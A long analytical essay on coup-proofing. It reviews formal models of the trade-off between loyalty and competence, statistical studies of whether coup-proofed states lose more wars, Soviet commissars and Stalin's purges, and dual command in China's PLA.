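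However, the ruler achieves this without hiring a worse general. Competence and resources both add to fighting power, but only resources cost money. A general who is half as able needs twice the resources to reach the same strength. A ruler who wants a weaker army should therefore hire the best general he can find and give him fewer resources. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that choosing between loyalty and competence is a "false choice".

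In this model, a ruler can also strengthen his army by appointing men from a favoured group, such as his own sect. Suppose the general belongs to a group whose benefit from the existing order is 0.40 instead of 0.25. Facing a threat of 1, he would stay loyal even with the ideal fighting power of 3, so the ruler would no longer need to limit it. This works only while the group has enough able men, and Quinlivan's calculations for Syria and Iraq show how quickly a small community runs out of them.

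The claim that a ruler need not choose between loyalty and competence relies on the strong assumptions that he can see how competent each general is, pays nothing extra for competence, and can set each general's resources precisely. It also assumes that a smaller budget makes an able general less dangerous. This is plausible if a coup is a battle against the palace guards, but less so if the general's advantage is knowing whom to recruit and when to strike. The ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model could not solve his problem by giving the vizier fewer troops, because the danger comes from the vizier's good judgement.

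Resources may also be less useful in a coup than the model implies. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that submarines and fighter jets might help against a foreign enemy without helping an officer seize the capital. A ruler who can spend his money on such weapons faces less of a dilemma, whichever general he appoints.

### When the ruler misjudges the threat

McMahon and Slantchev explain why coups could happen even if rulers can always prevent them by adjusting the army's resources. They assume that the general knows how large a threat the enemy poses and the ruler does not. A ruler who is fairly sure that the threat is small gives the army only enough to deal with a small one. The general stays loyal, but the army is unprepared if the threat turns out to be large. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably large gives the army more. If the threat is actually small, the general knows that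 he has little to fear from the enemy and attempts a coup. Because of this risk, the ruler may still give the army less than it would need against a large threat.

In this account, disagreement about the threat causes coups. Such disagreement can be greatest during a long peace, because nobody has recent fighting to learn from. This would fit other researchers' finding, cited by McMahon and Slantchev, that coups are less likely during wars.

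They also examine what Saddam Hussein did with his generals after the war with Iran. If he had put up with able commanders only because Iran was dangerous, we would expect him to replace them once the danger had passed, whereas a ruler who always wants the ablest generals would keep them. The Iraqi high command of 1987–88 had 27 members besides Saddam. By 1990 or 1991, 11 held the same post, 8 had been promoted, two had died, and two had retired. The fate of the other four is unknown. Even if Saddam had purged all four, he would have kept 76 percent of those still alive.

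This is weak evidence against the idea that he feared ability in itself. The men he kept may have both fought well and had his trust. The figures also cover only the most senior commanders, and Iraq was at war again within about two years, which gave him little time to return to his old habits.

McMahon and Slantchev also dispute that Saddam knowingly chose incompetent officers in 1980. According to a study they cite, he believed that any leader of the Ba'th party could be a competent commander. On this account, he misjudged who was competent and replaced commanders when he realized his mistake during the war. A ruler can therefore damage his army without knowingly giving up competence for loyalty.

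### Why a moderate risk of war may be the most dangerous

Suppose the able general in the worked example becomes more loyal as war becomes more likely, so that the risk of a coup falls steadily from 15 percent when war is impossible to zero when it is certain. The loyal general is then the better choice only until t reaches about 0.26, instead of 0.38.

But coup risk may not fall so steadily. *Soldiers or Bureaucrats?* (Leon 2009) models a politician who decides in each period whether the army will prepare for war or do civilian work, such as building roads or running banks. Only an army that prepares for war is strong enough to win one or stage a coup. The general values both a say in policy and victory in war.

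If war is unlikely, the politician keeps the army busy with civilian work. He will lose a war if one comes, but he accepts that small risk to avoid coups. If war is very likely, he has the army prepare for it, and the general has little desire to take power because governing would distract him from winning. Coups are most likely between these extremes, when war is too likely for the politician to neglect defence but not likely enough to make the general give up his political ambitions.

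Leon compares how often countries were at war between 1965 and 1999 with how often they had coups, and finds that coups were least common where war was either rare or very frequent. The result depends on generals caring more about winning than about governing once war is certain. A general who mainly wanted power or money might remain a danger to the ruler however likely war was.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can make an able general safe by limiting the general's resources. In Leon's model, by contrast, the politician has only two options, so he sometimes has to choose between an army that would lose any war and one that may turn on him. How bad the dilemma is therefore depends partly on how finely a ruler can control his army's strength.

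### An army that will not fight for the ruler

So far we have assumed that a general who doesn't seize power defends the ruler. In Paine's 2022 model, introduced in the first section, a dictator chooses between building a competent army and protecting himself against a coup. He also faces outsiders, such as rebels or a protest movement. The army can defend him, seize power itself, or be disloyal in another way, by standing aside and letting the outsiders win.

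In Paine's model, a competent army may stand aside because it expects to outlast the regime. A good army is of little use to a dictator if it won't fight for him, so Paine disputes earlier theories, which predicted that a dictator would choose competence when outsiders were strong because he would need a good army to defeat them.

In the worked example, let t now be the probability of an uprising. The able general would defeat it 80 percent of the time if he fought, but he fights for the ruler only half the time, so he saves the ruler in 40 percent of uprisings. The loyal general always fights and wins half the time. The ruler's chance of survival is now 0.85 × (1 − 0.6t) with the able general and 0.97 × (1 − 0.5t) with the loyal one. The ruler is safer with the loyal general at every value of t, by a margin that grows from 12 percentage points when there is no threat to 14.5 when an uprising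 is certain.

A greater threat of uprising makes loyalty more valuable to the ruler, which is the opposite of the effect of a greater threat of foreign war. If the probability of an uprising is 80 percent, the ruler prefers the able general only if that general is at least 76 percent likely to fight.

This reversal depends on what the army expects from the winners. Officers may do well under a new government that needs them to keep order. They have much more to fear from a foreign conqueror or from revolutionaries who mean to disband the army. Paine's argument is therefore strongest when a popular movement wants to remove the ruler but leave the rest of the state intact. In that case, the ruler's fall may also harm the state less than defeat in a war would.

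### Rulers who can survive defeat

The worked example also assumed that a ruler who loses a war always loses power. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, reviews research suggesting that rulers who have protected themselves against coups often stay in power after a defeat. A defeated army might want to punish the ruler, but his coup-proofing has left it unable to. Saddam Hussein lost the war over Kuwait in 1991 and remained in power for another twelve years.

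Let d be the chance that a lost war removes the ruler. The loyal general is the better choice for him as long as the chance of war, t, is below about 0.38 / d. If defeat removes him only half the time, the threshold doubles from about 0.38 to 0.76. If d is below about 0.38, he is safer with the loyal general even when war is certain. The state still suffers the full harm of every defeat, so its interests differ more from the ruler's as he becomes better protected.

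A ruler may want things besides survival, such as a richer country or a famous victory, and may accept some danger from able subordinates to get them. In later work, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression can make him less willing to accept that danger. Repression reduces the threat to him but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence. His decisions get worse, and in their model bad decisions and repression reinforce each other. They give Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation drive as examples of disastrous decisions that better-informed subordinates had no chance of stopping.

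## Do coup-proofed states lose more wars?

Talmadge compared four armies in detail, while other researchers have compared many more states in less detail. They score each state for coup-proofing and each battle or war for how it went. They use regression, a statistical method that estimates how one score changes with the other while holding things like army size constant. The results depend heavily on how they assign these scores.

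### Casualties in battle

One measure of how well an army fought is the loss exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. Biddle and Long (2004), in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, used this ratio to find out why democracies seemed to fight well. They preferred it to victory or defeat because both sides can gain something from a battle. After Egypt crossed the Suez Canal in 1973, for example, Israel encircled an Egyptian army, but President Sadat's standing in the Arab world rose.

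Their data covered 381 battles from the Russo-Japanese War to the Arab–Israeli war of 1982, of which 223 had complete enough records to use. For each war, they noted which side had had more coups in the previous five years. When that side was the attacker, the logarithm of the loss ratio was 0.40 higher, after allowing for numbers, weapons, democracy, schooling and culture. If this is a natural logarithm, the attacker suffered about 1.5 times as many casualties for each one it inflicted as it otherwise would have. An army that would have lost 300 men for the enemy's 200 would instead have lost about 450.

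When the defender had experienced more coups, the ratio moved in the attacker's favour by only 0.15, which could be due to chance. If coup-prone states have worse armies, they should do worse in defence too. But the disadvantage might be greater in attack, because attacking usually takes more coordination than holding a position.

A history of coups also explains little of the variation in loss ratios between battles. Coups, schooling, democracy, numbers and weapons together accounted for 8 percent of it. Adding culture, which Biddle and Long measured crudely by each country's main religion, raised this to 42 percent.

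The data have other weaknesses. All battles between the same two states in one war share one coup score, so the 223 battles provide far fewer than 223 independent comparisons. In 1984, reviewers checked 159 entries in the original data set and found 67 percent of them wrong. The US Army then revised the data set twice. Biddle and Long checked 33 entries against official histories and corrected six that were off by 20 percent or more. They argue that the remaining errors are probably unrelated to coups, and so would tend to hide a real relationship rather than create a false one.

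In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) kept the loss ratio but replaced the coup count with a measure of coup-proofing itself. They measured counterbalancing, counting only ground forces able to fight off a coup, such as an army, a presidential guard or an armed gendarmerie. Because a tiny guard is a poor check on a huge army, they weighted these forces by size. Their "effective number" of forces is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each force's share of the troops. A state with two equal forces scores 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. If one force has 90 percent of the troops and the other 10 percent, the score is 1 / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2.

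They then compared the two sides in each engagement. According to Sudduth's summary, the more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more attackers died for each defender killed. The comparison has to be relative because two heavily coup-proofed armies may fight equally badly, as Iraq and Iran did for much of their war.

Libya, for example, lost badly to Chad in the 1980s despite having far more advanced weapons. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, describes how Muammar Gaddafi rotated and purged his commanders without warning and banned permanent division-level commands, so officers had to put divisions together in the field. Accounts of the fighting mention no tactical counterattacks by Libyan troops.

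### States without coups

Neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup when they fought in 1991, so a study that counts coups would give them the same score. But as Narang and Talmadge (2018) point out in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, the two countries had avoided coups for opposite reasons. American officers accepted a strong democratic norm against seizing power, while Saddam Hussein had purged officers who might have been able to overthrow him and filled the army with men he considered loyal.

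This problem probably makes coup-proofing look less harmful than it is. If coup-proofing works, a heavily coup-proofed state has no coups and is grouped with stable democracies. Its poor results then lower that group's average and narrow the gap between that group and states with recent coups. Biddle and Long's estimate may therefore understate the harm from coup-proofing. It may also partly reflect the damage that coups themselves can do to an army by dividing its officers.

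Pilster and Böhmelt's measure avoids this problem, but it leaves out how a ruler promotes or trains his officers. If the Republican Guard counts as a separate force, its rapid growth after 1986 would have raised Iraq's counterbalancing score while Saddam was relaxing his other controls on the Guard.

States may also divide their forces for reasons unrelated to coups. Pilster and Böhmelt acknowledge this in later work with Andrea Ruggeri, *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, but still regard counterbalancing as the core of coup-proofing. *Coup-Proofing: Latent Concept and Measurement* (2023) provides a newer measure that combines several indicators for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. It uses item response theory to estimate how far each regime has coup-proofed, much as examiners use it to estimate a student's ability from answers to many questions. This should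 be less misleading than any single indicator, although it can only reflect practices that leave a record.

### Victory and defeat

To capture more of what rulers do to their armies, Narang and Talmadge built the Wartime Civil-military Relations Data Set, which covers states that fought interstate wars over roughly the last century. Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* reports that they answered thirteen questions about each state at the time of each war. Some questions are directly about coup-proofing, such as whether an intelligence service watched the regular army. Others cover whether the army had recently repressed dissent, or whether officers and civilian leaders had a regular forum to exchange information.

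The researchers compared these answers with who won. States that coup-proofed, or whose armies had a significant internal role, were substantially less likely to win, even after accounting for regime type and material capabilities.

Armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit, such as ethnicity or ideology, were about three times as likely to lose as those that did not, according to Chicago Policy Review. Political indoctrination, paramilitary organisations and heavily armed police made no significant difference.

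The result for officers fits Talmadge's earlier argument that promotion is one of the main ways rulers damage their armies. But the threefold difference is suspiciously large. If it refers to probabilities, armies that chose officers on merit can have lost at most a third of their wars, because the others cannot have lost more than all of theirs. Armies that excluded officers probably had other disadvantages too. Testing many practices also risks false positives. If none of thirteen practices mattered and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent significance test would still be about 49 percent. Several related indicators did point the same way, which is some reassurance.

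The result for paramilitaries seems to conflict with Pilster and Böhmelt's finding on counterbalancing, possibly because the two studies measure different things. A country can have a paramilitary force that is too small to check the army, and an army can lose more men than its enemy and still win the war. Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, found that states with greater military capabilities were more likely to win their wars, whatever their wealth or form of government. Victory is therefore a poor guide to how well an army used its resources. A coup-proofed state may also avoid defeat through alliances or chemical weapons, even if its army fights badly. The lack of a significant effect makes the case against paramilitaries weaker than the case against choosing officers for loyalty, but it does not prove that paramilitaries are harmless.

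Armies that took a large part in running the country also lost at nearly three times the rate of armies that did not. Coup-proofing may not be the cause. Some of these armies may have been powerful enough to demand a share of government, and officers who spend their time governing have less time to prepare for war. But a ruler who fears a coup may also choose to give the army civilian work, as in Leon's model.

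### Civil wars

A weak army may also encourage rebellion, since rebels are more likely to fight if they think they can win. In *Trading coups for civil war*, Powell examined 49 African states between 1970 and 2000, using Pilster and Böhmelt's effective number of forces. For each country and year, he recorded whether a new conflict between the government and another group killed at least 25 people in battle.

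He estimated that a typical state with one effective force had a 1.1 percent chance of a new civil conflict in any year. The chance was 1.8 percent with two forces, 3.2 percent with three and 5.9 percent with four. These estimates account for income, population, mountains, ethnic and religious divisions, earlier conflict, and coup attempts in the same year.

The last figure is more than five times the first, but it depends on unusual cases. In Powell's later worldwide sample of authoritarian states, half the scores were 1.6 or lower. The estimates are also imprecise. Each additional force multiplied the odds of conflict by about 1.7, but the usual margin of error ranges from almost no effect to roughly triple the odds.

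An outbreak of civil war is also only indirect evidence about the quality of the army, because coup-proofing can strengthen rebels as well as weaken the government. Powell cites the political scientist Philip Roessler, who found that ethnic groups recently expelled from African governments were better able to organise a rebellion than groups that had never held power. A purge might therefore lead to war even if the army fought as well as before.

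Powell's 2017 study, cited earlier, suggests another explanation. Many coup-proofed states have good troops but keep them near the ruler. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire refused to send his well-trained Special Presidential Division to fight in the Shaba conflicts of the 1970s, although his regular army was struggling and his air force accidentally bombed friendly soldiers. If this reluctance to deploy good troops is the main problem, counterbalancing should lead to civil war mostly where the ruler has reason to fear a coup.

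To test this, Powell used data on 107 authoritarian states from 1971 to 2011. He estimated the risk of a coup in each country and year from conditions such as wealth, growth, military spending and the time since the last coup. He excluded 38 events from the civil conflict data because they were really coups. Otherwise, states at high risk of a coup might have seemed prone to civil war only because the data counted their coups as civil wars.

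Counterbalancing had no clear effect on civil conflict when the risk of a coup was close to zero. When the estimated risk was 10 percent a year, each additional force multiplied the odds of civil conflict by about 1.6, and when it was 20 percent, each multiplied them by about 3.5. A state with three effective forces had a 1.5 percent chance of a new conflict in a given year when it faced almost no coup risk, and a 5.8 percent chance when its coup risk was 20 percent.

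Two equally divided armies can therefore have different effects, depending on whether the ruler dares to use his best troops. Powell suggests that unwillingness to commit fully to a fight may be a bigger problem for dictators than the poor casualty ratios that Pilster and Böhmelt found. But his data cannot show this directly, because they record when wars broke out and not which units the ruler sent to fight.

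### Distance from the capital

Government troops tend to fight less effectively the further they are from the capital. *Capital gains* (2026) argues that the strength of this effect depends on how much the ruler counterbalances. If so, a study that averages over all battles may get a different answer depending on where they were fought.

Counterbalancing may do the most harm to regular units close enough to the capital to threaten the ruler. South Vietnam's 1st Division, for example, fought well far from Saigon. But the harm could also be worst far from the capital, because a ruler who keeps his best troops close to the palace leaves worse ones to guard the border, as Maliki did in 2014.

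Suppose that counterbalancing makes troops near the border 30 percent less effective but doesn't affect troops near the capital. A study of border wars would find a large effect, while a study of fighting around capitals would find none. If battles were split evenly between the two, the average effect would be 15 percent, which would be wrong for both places. This matters when comparing the studies above, because wars between states often begin at a border, whereas a rebellion can start almost anywhere.

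### Does coup-proofing cause the defeats?

Poor states tend to have weaker armies and more coups, so poverty might explain why coup-prone states do badly in battle. The political scientist Michael Beckley examined 381 battles fought since 1900. The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010) reports that income per person was the best single predictor of who won. When Beckley held income constant, democracy, Western culture and good relations between governments and armies no longer explained differences in military power.

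This is a serious challenge to the earlier battle studies. Biddle and Long controlled for years of schooling, which is related to wealth but not the same. Narang and Talmadge controlled for material capabilities, but a large, poor country can have a lot of soldiers and weapons. On the other hand, if coups and purges help keep a country poor, part of the damage they do to its army comes through poverty, and Beckley's method, which holds income constant, would attribute that part to income. His result also concerns civil-military relations in general, so he could have misclassified a coup-proofed state that had avoided coups as having good relations.

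Comparing each country with itself over time avoids some of these difficulties. In one version of his 2017 analysis, Powell looked only at changes within each country, so lasting differences between countries, such as terrain or colonial history, could not produce the result. He still found that counterbalancing became more dangerous as coup risk rose. But this version could use only 45 of the 107 countries, and its result was near the threshold of statistical significance. Something else that changed within a country at the same time could also explain the result, such as a political crisis that led the ruler to build a guard force and others to rebel.

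*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) argues that dictators divide their forces after failed coups, when the army is less able to retaliate. In it, Artem Kyzym compared changes in countries with failed coups to changes in countries without them, and found that this practice, known as counterbalancing, increased moderately after failed coups. But by then the army may also have lost officers to prison or exile, so a researcher could easily blame the new guard force for damage that the coup had already done.

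Researchers usually assume that the rulers at greatest risk of a coup do the most coup-proofing. If those rulers also had the weakest states, coup-proofing would look more harmful than it is. Sudduth disputes the assumption in *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival*, arguing that leaders become less likely to begin coup-proofing as the risk of a coup rises. The most heavily coup-proofed states might then be ones whose rulers were secure enough to confront their armies, so we cannot assume that this bias always exaggerates the harm.

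Rulers also have some choice over which wars they fight. Powell (2014) studied the link between fear of coups and international conflict from 1962 to 2000 in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*. Leaders at risk of a coup may start a conflict abroad to distract the army or the public. Coup-proofing reduces both the need for that distraction and the army's ability to provide it. In his dissertation, Powell found that coup-proofing discouraged leaders from starting disputes with other states.

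If coup-proofed rulers avoid wars they would lose, data on actual wars will understate the damage coup-proofing does. Suppose a coup-proofed army would win 30 percent of all the wars it might fight, and a similar army without coup-proofing would win 50 percent. If the coup-proofed ruler fights only when his chances look good, he might win 45 percent of his actual wars, and the data would show a gap of five percentage points instead of 20. The data could also overstate the damage, because foreign enemies may choose to attack states whose armies they know to be weak. Data on battles have the same problem, because battles happen only in wars that someone has decided to fight. Biddle and Long partly address it by controlling for the number of troops on each side, so that a ruler who fights only when he has more men does not appear to have a better army for that reason alone.

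War can also change relations between a ruler and his army. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani 2016) found that coups became less likely during long wars between states. A study that counted coups during a war might therefore confuse the effects of the war with its causes. Biddle and Long avoided this by counting coups only in the five years before each war. But a ruler may treat his army differently once the war is under way. A score for Iraq in 1980, for example, would miss Saddam's later reforms.

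### How strong is the evidence?

Coup-proofing probably makes armies less effective. Most of the main studies find harm, using different outcomes and several measures of coup-proofing. Some of their errors, such as treating Iraq in 1991 as a state with healthy civil-military relations, should make that harm look smaller than it is. Talmadge's cases also suggest harm, and differences in wealth between countries cannot explain the contrast she found within Iraq's army.

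The size of the effect is much less certain. Biddle and Long's estimate of about 1.5 times as many casualties concerns coups, not coup-proofing, and applies only to attackers. The threefold difference in defeats is probably partly due to those states' other weaknesses. Powell's estimates for civil war range from no effect to a large one, depending on how much the ruler fears a coup. There is no good basis for a single figure, such as the percentage of fighting power that a typical ruler gives up.

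The evidence is also stronger for some practices than for others. Excluding able officers is clearly linked to defeat, and how it causes defeat is well documented. The evidence on separate guard forces is mixed, and the harm they do seems to depend on where they are stationed and whether the ruler will let them fight.

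## Did commissars and dual command weaken the armies that had them?

Most statistical studies of coup-proofing count coups, guard forces or excluded officers. Few cover commissars, the loyalty measure most closely associated with communist states. A commissar is a political officer who works beside a military commander to secure obedience to the ruling party. Under dual command, the commissar must agree to the commander's orders. This usually slows decisions, and the commissar may know much less about fighting than the commander. But a government that can check its commanders' orders may be willing to employ commanders it would otherwise dismiss.

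### How an order gets approved

The Red Army adopted dual command in 1918, a few months after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia. Its founder, Trotsky (1918), in *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars*, laid down how an order should pass from a commander to his troops:

1. The commander drafts the order. The commissar is present and receives the same reports and dispatches.
2. The commissar signs the order if he believes that it has a military purpose. His signature does not mean that he thinks it wise.
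3. If he thinks it unwise, he cannot cancel it. He reports his objection to the next higher military council.
4. If he has grounds to suspect a counter-revolutionary motive, he can cancel it.
5. Once he has signed, the order has the force of law, and he must see that the troops carry it out to the letter.

The commander alone was responsible for the military result. Trotsky, in *Trotsky on Labor, Discipline, Order*, described the army's leading bodies as consisting of one military specialist and two political commissars.

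Under these rules, the commander judged tactics and the commissar judged motives. But the commissar had to infer the motive largely from the order itself. A retreat might save an army or hand a city to the enemy, and a commissar who knew little about war could not easily tell which. It was also safer for him to hold up a sound order than to pass a treasonous one, because he personally vouched for every order he signed but did not answer for a lost battle.

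Even a fairly good commissar could do a lot of damage by stopping honest orders. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 in every 1,000 orders are treasonous, and that the commissar stops all of them but also 5 percent of the honest ones. He will then stop about 60 orders, of which about 50 are honest. If treason is rarer, false alarms will make up an even larger share of the orders he stops.

An ordinary disagreement about tactics should have caused little delay under Trotsky's rules, because the order went ahead while the commissar complained to his superiors. Delays came when a commissar took bad tactics as a sign of disloyalty, or when nobody could find him to sign the order.

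### Employing officers the regime did not trust

In 1918 former Tsarist officers filled about 75 percent of the Red Army's command posts, according to a figure cited in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025). The Bolsheviks were fighting a civil war and had not had time to train their own officers. That July, Trotsky told the Fifth Congress of Soviets that the army had to use the old officers just as it used the Tsar's machine guns and armoured cars. He accepted that some might turn traitor, but said the government ran the same risk with the specialists it had kept on in the railways and banks.

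Delegates to the Fifth Congress of Soviets agreed in their *Soviet Resolution on Military Matters* (1918), which called for the widest use of the former tsarist officers' knowledge and made commissars the guardians of the army's bond with the regime. It also set the death penalty for any officer who used his post to conspire against the regime.

The old officers also faced threats to their families. In *Holding Families of Officers Hostage*, Trotsky demanded lists of commanders who had gone over to the enemy and details of the relatives to be arrested. We therefore cannot credit the commissars alone with keeping the old officers obedient.

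The strongest argument for commissars is that Trotsky's alternative was an army without most of its trained officers. Critics tend instead to compare an army under commissars with the same army without them.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a ruler choosing between two generals, a commissar cuts the able general's coup risk from 15 percent to 5 but hampers him enough to raise his risk of losing a war from 20 percent to 25. If the chance of war is 20 percent, the ruler's chance of survival is 0.95 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.2), or about 90 percent, compared with 87 percent under the loyal general and 82 percent under the able one without a commissar. The state's risk of losing a war is 5 percent, half the risk under the loyal general.

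In this example, the commissar makes the able general less effective, but the state still has a better army than the ruler would otherwise have allowed. The ruler would still prefer the able general with a commissar unless the commissar raised that general's risk of defeat above about 41 percent. But the argument no longer holds once the ruler has able officers he trusts, because the commissar then makes them less effective and prevents very little.

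### Soviet reversals, 1918–42

Trotsky saw dual command as temporary. In *The Red Army on a Peace Footing* (Revolutionary War Council of the Republic, 1923), he explained that the revolutionaries had not known the soldier's trade and predicted that commander and commissar would increasingly be the same person.

His successor, Mikhail Frunze, began the change to single command in 1925. *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command* (Connolly, 1981) reports that by then more than 75 percent of corps commanders belonged to the Communist Party, as did almost half of those commanding companies, regiments and divisions. The army made the change unit by unit, once it considered each commander politically reliable. Political officers then stopped countersigning military orders and kept to political work. Connolly dates the end of the process to 1931. *The Political Officer in the Soviet Army*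 (O'Grady, 1980) reports that 90 percent of commanders had full powers by 1932, and that most of those who gained real independence had been commissars.

Stalin brought dual command back in 1937. Allen, Chao and Kinsella (2013), in *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective*, date the new requirement for political officers in every regiment and larger unit to May, and a formal statute followed in August. O'Grady attributes the change to an influx of reserve officers from outside the Party. Connolly points to the army's growth from 586,000 to 1,433,000 men in the decade to 1937, and to a fall in its Party membership from 300,000 in 1932 to 150,000 in 1935. Bruz (2025), in *A Comparative Historical Analysis of the Views of Anglo-American and Soviet Historians*, found that Western historians generally link the commissars' return to the coming purge, while Soviet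 historians' assessments varied with when they were writing. The timing favours the Western view, since arrests of senior officers rose sharply in May 1937. The army's rapid growth and its many men from outside the Party would also have made a suspicious ruler more nervous.

On 12 August 1940 the Soviet government abolished the commissars. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940) justified this on the grounds that they had fulfilled their basic tasks and that the commanders had gained greatly in strength. This was an odd claim about an officer corps that had just been purged. A costly war with Finland had ended five months earlier and may have been the more pressing reason, though the decree does not mention it.

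Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, and the commissars returned on 16 July. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941) presented them mainly as help for overworked regimental and divisional commanders. O'Grady again sees their return as a response to the huge numbers of reserve officers from outside the Party whom the army was calling up. The new commissars had more responsibility than Trotsky's, because they answered equally with the commander for everything their unit did in battle. Sharing the blame for a defeat gives a commissar less reason to obstruct a sound order, but it also makes him more likely to interfere in tactics.

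The last reversal came on 9 October 1942, and this time the government nearly admitted that commissars did harm. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) declared that the commanders had proved their devotion in battle, and that keeping the commissars could become "a drag on the improvement of the administration of troops". It also called for more commissars to move into command, since many had learned enough about war to lead troops.

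The commissars' replacements, later known as zampolits, were deputies to the commander but also answered to the political officer of the next higher unit. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, defence minister in the mid-1950s, tried to weaken them further by abolishing the post of company political officer and barring political officers from rising above colonel. Party leaders dismissed him in 1957 and undid these reforms, but kept single command.

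The timing of the Red Army's defeats and victories does not support blaming commissars for the losses of 1941 or crediting their removal for winning the war. When Germany invaded, the army had been under single command for ten months, and it suffered three weeks of disaster before the commissars returned. Under dual command, it suffered further enormous defeats but also stopped the Germans outside Moscow. It fought much better after dual command ended in October 1942, but by then its surviving commanders had more than a year's experience of fighting the Germans.

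The Soviet government turned to commissars when it did not know or trust many of its officers, and removed the commissars when it thought the officers had proved themselves. New officers tend to fight badly with or without a commissar. An army with commissars would therefore probably do worse than one without them, even if the commissars did no harm.

### The purges and the defeats of 1941

A purge is the removal of officers because a ruler doubts their loyalty, whatever the official charge. Stalin's purge of 1937–38 was among the most severe on record. Zakharov and Sonin traced 1,844 men who held a rank equivalent to general at the end of 1936. The authorities imprisoned or killed more than half of them, executing at least 780.

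Zakharov and Sonin, economists who had both earlier helped to build models in which a dictator has reason to fear able subordinates, looked for evidence that Stalin had singled out such men. They used age as a rough guide to ability, because in an army that promotes on merit, a man who reaches a given rank early is probably better than one who reaches it late. Among officers of the same rank, those ten years younger had a risk of imprisonment or death about 14 to 17 percentage points higher. The estimated risk was 66 percent at age 40 and 38 percent at age 60. In the first year of the war with Germany, however, younger officers were more likely to be promoted. Zakharov and Sonin infer that Stalin had removed the kind of men he later needed, though they acknowledge that this evidence is only a correlation.

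Age is a doubtful measure of ability. They also point out that younger men take more political risks, so Stalin could have feared young officers because they were more likely to rebel, not because they were better generals. Their data include a more direct sign of success in war, the Order of the Red Banner, which was the only Soviet military decoration until 1930. Officers who had won it by 1926 did not face a significantly different risk from other officers.

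They found little sign that Stalin was reacting to an actual plot. A ruler who knows of a conspirator should concentrate arrests on that man's associates, while one guarding against an unknown future plot does better to spread them through the whole officer network. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the best-known victim, went on trial with seven other commanders in June 1937. Men who had served under them faced a slightly higher risk of arrest in the months around the trial, but their risk over the whole purge was not significantly higher than anyone else's.

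After Stalin's death, Soviet officers and historians put much of the blame for the defeats of 1941 on the purge. Roger Reese (2014), writing for HistoryNet, thinks they exaggerated. Historians used to estimate that the purge had claimed as many as 50,000 of about 100,000 officers. Drawing on newly opened archives, Reese estimates that it claimed at most 12.5 percent of the officer corps. By mid-1940, nearly a third of those who had lost both their Party membership and their posts had regained them.

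Reese puts more weight on the army's growth, from 1.3 million men in 1937 to 4.5 million in 1941. The army was already short of about 10,000 officers before the terror began in earnest, and by the end of 1938 it was short of 73,000. Zakharov and Sonin cite a count of 24,000 officers discharged in 1937–38 and never reinstated, so even if the army had kept them all, it would still have lacked about 49,000. It filled the gaps quickly, and nearly half of the officers it commissioned in 1938–39 were junior lieutenants with six months' training or less, whereas their predecessors had typically had four years. A week before the invasion, half of all Soviet officers had served for two years or less, and lieutenants as young as 19 were commanding companies and even some battalions.

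Part of this disagreement comes from counting different people. Losing one officer in eight is a modest loss for an army that commissions tens of thousands of new ones each year, but losing more than half of the generals is serious because corps commanders can't be trained in a short course. Reese agrees that the purge fell hardest on colonels and above. But he doubts that it took the best of them, since Zhukov, Konev and other very capable generals survived, and most senior officers had little formal military education.

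Fear and suspicion are harder to measure. Whitewood's thesis, *The Red Army and the Terror*, finds that the purge affected at least 35,000 army leaders and caused huge turmoil. Reese adds that months of propaganda about traitors in uniform made soldiers more willing to believe their own commander might be a traitor. That suspicion would have damaged command and information sharing, two of the four activities in Talmadge's account, even in units that had lost nobody.

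The purge probably made the defeats of 1941 worse, mainly by weakening the higher commands. But the Red Army had tripled in size in four years and would have been short of competent officers anyway, and the speed of the German attack left it little time to recover.

Stalin used commissars to find disloyal officers, but he ended up trusting neither group. Reese reports that the army discharged 1,336 colonels and generals in 1937 and 1938, along with 1,385 commissars of equivalent rank.

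### China's party committees

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) modelled its political officers on the Soviet Union's, and it still has dual command. Every unit from the company upwards has a political officer with the same authority as its commander. The political officer normally serves as secretary of the unit's Communist Party committee, and the commander as deputy secretary.

*PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (December 2025), a US Army assessment, describes how a plan moves through this system. The staff drafts it, the party committee reviews it, the political officer approves it for the Party, and the commander gives final approval. The committee votes on all major decisions, and both officers are supposed to accept the result. In larger units, a standing committee of five or six people does the daily work, according to Lim's *Should Modern Western Militaries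 Have Political Commissars?* (2026). The commander then carries out the military side of its decisions and the political officer the political side.

A Chinese party committee has more authority than Trotsky's rules gave commissars, who were supposed to judge only whether an order was honest. The committee also decides whether the plan is good.

In an emergency, either the commander or the political officer can act alone, but he must later submit his decision to the committee for review. This removes the delay when it would do the most harm, if the officer is sure he is facing an emergency. Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, thinks the term "emergency" may be too vague for a smooth switch to single command. A cautious commander might well wait for the committee's approval if he expects to have to defend himself before it, with the political officer as its secretary.

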